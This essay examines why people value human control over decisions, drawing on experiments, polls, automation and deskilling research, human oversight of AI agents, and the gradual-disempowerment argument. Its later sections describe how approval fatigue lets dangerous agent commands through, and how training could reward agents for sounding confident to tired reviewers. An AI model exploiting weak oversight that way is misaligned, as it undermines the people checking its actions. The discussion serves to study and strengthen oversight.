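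Offering a choice can have symbolic value even when the options hardly differ. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, describes how the philosopher Tom Walker applies Scanlon's idea to health care. A patient may not care which of two similar antibiotics she takes but still want her doctor to ask. Similarly, Omar might value the bank's offer of a choice of offices even if he doesn't much mind which he gets and takes the nearer one.

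### What people give up for control

Economists have tested whether people value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let participants keep control of a project or hand it to a partner, and asked how much effort the partner would have to promise before they would hand it over. Later the participants put a cash value on the gamble each option amounted to, with no decision attached. Someone who was indifferent between keeping control with a gamble worth €10 to her and giving up control for one worth €12 was in effect paying €2 to decide. Most participants paid something, and on average the gamble they gave up was worth about 17% more than the one they kept.

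This method separates the value of deciding from the value of the results better than most methods do. Asking for the cash values separately also rules out the explanation that participants just disliked the risk of handing over control. But the participants were giving up control of their own decisions, so we can learn little from the experiment about people like Omar, who never had control.

People are similarly attracted to having control over an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how well real high school students had done in a mathematics test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Those who could adjust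 the forecasts also made better predictions and earned more, because they stayed closer to the model than people who relied on their own judgement.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Participants who could move a forecast by two percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average. They seem to have wanted some control, but not much. Some may have thought their changes improved the forecasts, although a change of two percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5. In a further experiment, people also liked another person's forecasts better when they could adjust them, so the wish for control is not only a reaction to algorithms.

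A company could exploit this. If Lena's video app gave her a slider that barely changed her feed, she might be happier with the feed and trust it more. Her satisfaction would then be poor evidence that she had any real control.

### Fairness in the eyes of applicants

Applicants' views of a decision depend heavily on whether they got what they wanted. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which explanations helped people understand an algorithm's decisions, but a favourable result did more than the style of explanation to make the decisions seem fair. A bank that surveyed only the people it lent to could therefore conclude that either office was fair.

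People may also dislike a kind of decision regardless of who makes it, so someone who objects to an algorithm that sets bail may be objecting to bail itself. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants on average considered both hiring and bail to be unfair areas of decision-making.

The two offices avoid both problems, since researchers could compare applicants refused by one office with those refused by the other for the same kind of loan. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues ran experiments much like this. People reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but who decided made less difference when they were refused. People seem to find it harder to take credit for an algorithm's approval. The argument for human decisions is usually about people like Omar, but the 700 successful applicants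 may be the ones who miss having a person decide.

### Public opinion

Most Americans want people to keep the final say. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on loans, hiring, parole, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in those decisions. About three quarters wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. The survey's online sample was not random, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

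*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a random sample of 5,023 adults. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were unsure. But nearly three quarters would let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks.

Newer polls show similar worries. About eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll in which 62% of respondents saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

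One poll, however, found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would give an advanced AI system authority over public policymaking, according to The Christian Post's *Survey*. The Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, ran the poll with Rasmussen Reports and presented the result as a warning. The poll is weak evidence that young people want to hand power to AI, but it is a reason not to treat public opinion as settled.

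Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closest to the case of the two offices, because it asked people to imagine that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI. Many probably assumed that a second opinion would catch more mistakes, so these answers do not show that people would accept worse results to have a human read their scans. In practice, though, a reviewer can make the results of accurate software worse.

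### A bias or a value

One reason to call these attitudes a bias is how people react to mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many avoided the algorithm even after seeing it do better, and lost money as a result. One explanation, from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, is that people expect algorithms to make mistakes but believe that humans can be perfect. If so, the preference for human forecasters rests on a false belief, and better information should weaken it.

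But accepting a worse result is not always a mistake. Scanlon knows his wife would choose a better present, but he still has good reason to choose it himself. People also distinguish between tasks in ways that a general prejudice against machines would not explain. Kennedy and colleagues found that 70% would give AI at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, while 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment, which fits Scanlon's view that one's own choices have special value.

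Bias seems the better explanation for the forecasting experiments. The participants were guessing strangers' test scores for money, so they had little to express and owed nobody a hearing. Bias is a weaker explanation for attitudes to loans or parole. A refusal by software often comes without a useful explanation or a person to argue with, so it is sensible to prefer a human decision-maker unless one knows that both are available.

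A poll counts everyone who opposes automated loan decisions the same way, whatever their motives. One person may think that software makes more mistakes than people do, another may expect it to give no reasons, and a third may object even to accurate software that explains itself. Only the third values a human decision for its own sake.

Even if everyone agreed with the third person, that would not show they were right. If most applicants preferred a male clerk, the bank would still have no good reason to stop employing women. A survey can measure at most how much people value a choice. Scanlon distinguishes this from how much they should value it, given their own aims and how well they are likely to choose.

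To learn more, the bank could randomly assign consenting applicants to the clerk or the algorithm, and separately vary whether they get reasons, whether they can object, and whether the letter names someone accountable for the decision, for 16 versions in all. It could then tell applicants that the clerk and the algorithm reach the same decisions, and ask what they would pay to have the clerk next time. If a clerk costs €40 per application and the algorithm €2, using the clerk costs an extra €38,000 per 1,000 applications, or about €54 for each of the 700 borrowers.

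If applicants would pay for the clerk only when the algorithm gave no reasons, they wanted reasons, and the bank could provide those more cheaply without a clerk. If they would still pay when everything else was equal, they probably value a human decision in itself. Poorer applicants may have little money to offer, so the researchers should also ask how many extra days applicants would wait for the clerk.

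If a preference survived this test and borrowers were willing to cover the cost, that would settle the matter for Omar's loan. It would not settle cases where other people would be harmed. If keeping human judges meant jailing more people by mistake, supporters would need a reason that those people could not reasonably reject. It would not be enough that most of the public feels more comfortable with a judge.

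## Whether control can be taken back

Suppose Omar's bank closes the office where clerks decided on loans and sends every application to the algorithm. Ten years later the algorithm starts refusing people who could easily repay, and the bank wants its clerks back. The bank still has the right to take the decision back and can change the policy in a day, but it no longer has the ability to make the decisions itself, because the old clerks have retired and nobody who joined since has ever judged an application.

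Delegating a decision takes away less autonomy if the person can reverse it. Ana loses little by letting an assistant manage her savings if she could take over next month and do a reasonable job herself. All six views depend on people being able to take back control. A law that requires human decisions needs people who can make them, and a supervisor's stop button is of little use if nobody can do the work once the system stops. Letting whoever is more accurate decide requires people who still practise, or there will be nobody to compare the software with. Guidance is acceptable only if people can refuse it. A user or a union that wins the right to switch a system off gains little if they can't manage without it.

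### The irony of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can destroy this ability. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators had begun to watch computers do what they used to do by hand. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which mostly means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
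2. The operator therefore gets less practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need.
3. The operator also loses track of the current situation. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.
4. When the system fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal and has less.
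5. The better the system is, the more rarely it fails, and the worse these problems become.

Suppose a plant has 10,000 disturbances a year. If the software handles 90% of them, the operator deals with 1,000, or about four every working day. If it handles 99.9%, the operator deals with only ten a year, all of which the software failed to handle.

Watching the system is hard too. Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. It is also odd to ask operators to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

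### Skills lost and skills never learned

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The AI ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had almost 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

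The AI may not have caused all of this fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. A different mix of patients, or busier doctors, could explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start also had the largest fall, which may partly be chance, since more ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

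Two other studies found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but showed no clear lasting gain or loss afterwards. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched cases over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at detection from the start improved. That study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI. A review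 of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It seems that experienced doctors can lose skill within months, but that many do not.

All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced. Bainbridge worried more about the next generation, because the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand. People who learn a task with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

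Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Developers who had the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it averaged 86%, while those who handed over the work averaged 39%. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more capable ones may have chosen better. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could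 accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it.

Even a short session with an AI can weaken people's reasoning afterwards. In the second of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 adults worked on fraction problems, some of them with an AI that would give the answer to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The people who had asked for answers also skipped more problems, which suggests they had become less willing to persist. Across everyone who had been given the AI, though, the rise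 in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody lost money by giving up, so the results may not carry over to work people care about.

The design of the AI seems to matter a lot. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 school students in which GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it, and some of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that the effects range from clearly negative to clearly positive, probably depending on whether the person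 or the AI does the thinking, and that the effect on the population as a whole is not yet known.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse, because they take many steps quickly and often ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a website. The agent reads files, runs commands, installs software and changes its plan, describing all this faster than she can read. She has to judge whether each step is safe while keeping her own goal in mind. Most of the requests are harmless, so after a while she clicks "approve" without reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue.

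Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests made by the company's programming agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

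Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in them. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the automated check is very likely better at this task.

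The new arrangement still has Bainbridge's problem. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. By then she has had little practice at judging its requests, and the agent has just failed to find a safe way forward. Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes, which would require the same skill.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users of the same agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Many may just want something different, but they are at least reading the plans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together. That would work well for edits to a document, but the review would come too late if the agent had deleted a database that nobody had backed up.

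They also describe how training could make oversight worse. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward agents for sounding confident. The next users will then have even less reason to look closely. This risk is plausible, but nobody has measured it. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. People may still learn to judge agents, but some of the mistakes they make while learning will affect real files and money.

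People who oversee algorithms can lose motivation as well as attention. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, but the tutors still doubted that it had any effect on the assistant. A company could reduce that doubt by showing reviewers what their corrections changed.

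### Institutions that need people less

A whole society could lose control in a similar way, without any machine seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
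3. If AI does the work instead, people have less influence of both kinds.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

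The third step is the most important. Samir and the other couriers can bargain because a strike stops food deliveries. If robots delivered the food, the company could ignore a strike. Governments also depend on people's work, because they get much of their revenue from taxing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say.

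Competition makes it costly for a business to hold back from using algorithms. Using clerks instead of an algorithm costs Omar's bank about €54 more per borrower. If a rival uses only software and passes on the saving, customers who want the cheapest loan will go there. Omar's bank may then have to dismiss its clerks or close, even if its managers and most of its customers would rather keep the clerks.

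Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. It leaves out conflict and organised resistance, which have often changed how societies use a technology. People who lose their jobs may strike or elect a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect the companies that profit from AI to use their growing power against it. Much therefore depends on timing. Samir's union could demand a guaranteed role for human couriers now, while a strike would still hurt, but it will have much less to bargain with after the robots arrive. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring either, because it could involve major social conflict.

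Another reply is that democracies already look after many people whose work they do not need. Pensioners do well in many countries because they vote and because most workers expect to grow old. This suggests the third step is too strong for countries where elections work. The reply is less comforting for people in countries without free elections, who may have little power apart from their work.

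Laws can also remove the competitive disadvantage of automating less. If every bank had to keep some clerks, none would lose customers to a rival that kept none, although borrowers might turn to lenders abroad. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They make a good case that the pressure to automate exists, but their claim that the result would be irreversible is more speculative, since people have not yet had the chance to respond to most of the process.

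### What keeps delegation reversible

An airliner is a useful test case because, as Bainbridge points out, nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in flight. If the autopilot fails over the ocean, someone has to fly the plane. The crew can take back control safely only under certain conditions:

- practised skill: the pilots have flown by hand recently. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice in a simulator where that is impossible.
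- a working alternative: the controls and main instruments still work without the autopilot.
- records: the pilots can see what the autopilot has been doing. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct.
- authority to stop: a pilot can disconnect the autopilot without asking the airline first.
- no penalty for stopping: a pilot who expects a reprimand for a late arrival may leave the autopilot on too long.

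Omar's bank could keep its clerks in practice by giving them a random 50 of every 1,000 applications, without showing them the algorithm's answer. This would cost an extra €38 per application, or €1,900 in total, which is less than €3 per borrower. The bank could also use these cases to check whether the algorithm was still better than the clerks. But clerks who are used to 50 applications could not suddenly handle 1,000, so the bank would need trained staff in other departments and a plan for which loans could wait.

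Workers may value practice for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Signs that control is slipping

A single test cannot show whether people are losing control, because a low score may have been low from the start. An organisation would have to repeat the same measurements for years, starting before it introduces the software. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the first three measurements below, and the other two follow from the conditions for taking back control.

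| What to measure | Worrying trend | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each review | Falls while approvals stay level | Reviewers have become quicker |
| Share of outputs that reviewers reject | Falls | The software has improved |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Falls | The planted errors have become harder |
| Accuracy of people working without the software | Falls | The cases have become harder |
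| Time needed to return to manual work in a drill | Rises | The organisation has more cases |

The organisation can rule out some harmless explanations by using planted errors and test cases of equal difficulty every year. Nadia's score on planted errors would help show whether she was rejecting fewer flags because the software had improved or because her reviews had got worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff. A company that punished Nadia for a bad score would give her a reason to hide the decline.

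For a whole society, one useful measure is the share of income that goes to workers. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A long fall would suggest that the economy depends less on people, though they could still have plenty of money if they owned shares in the companies or received public payments. Researchers should therefore also track whether people can still change what institutions do, such as how often strikes win concessions and governments carry out policies that most voters want but large companies oppose.
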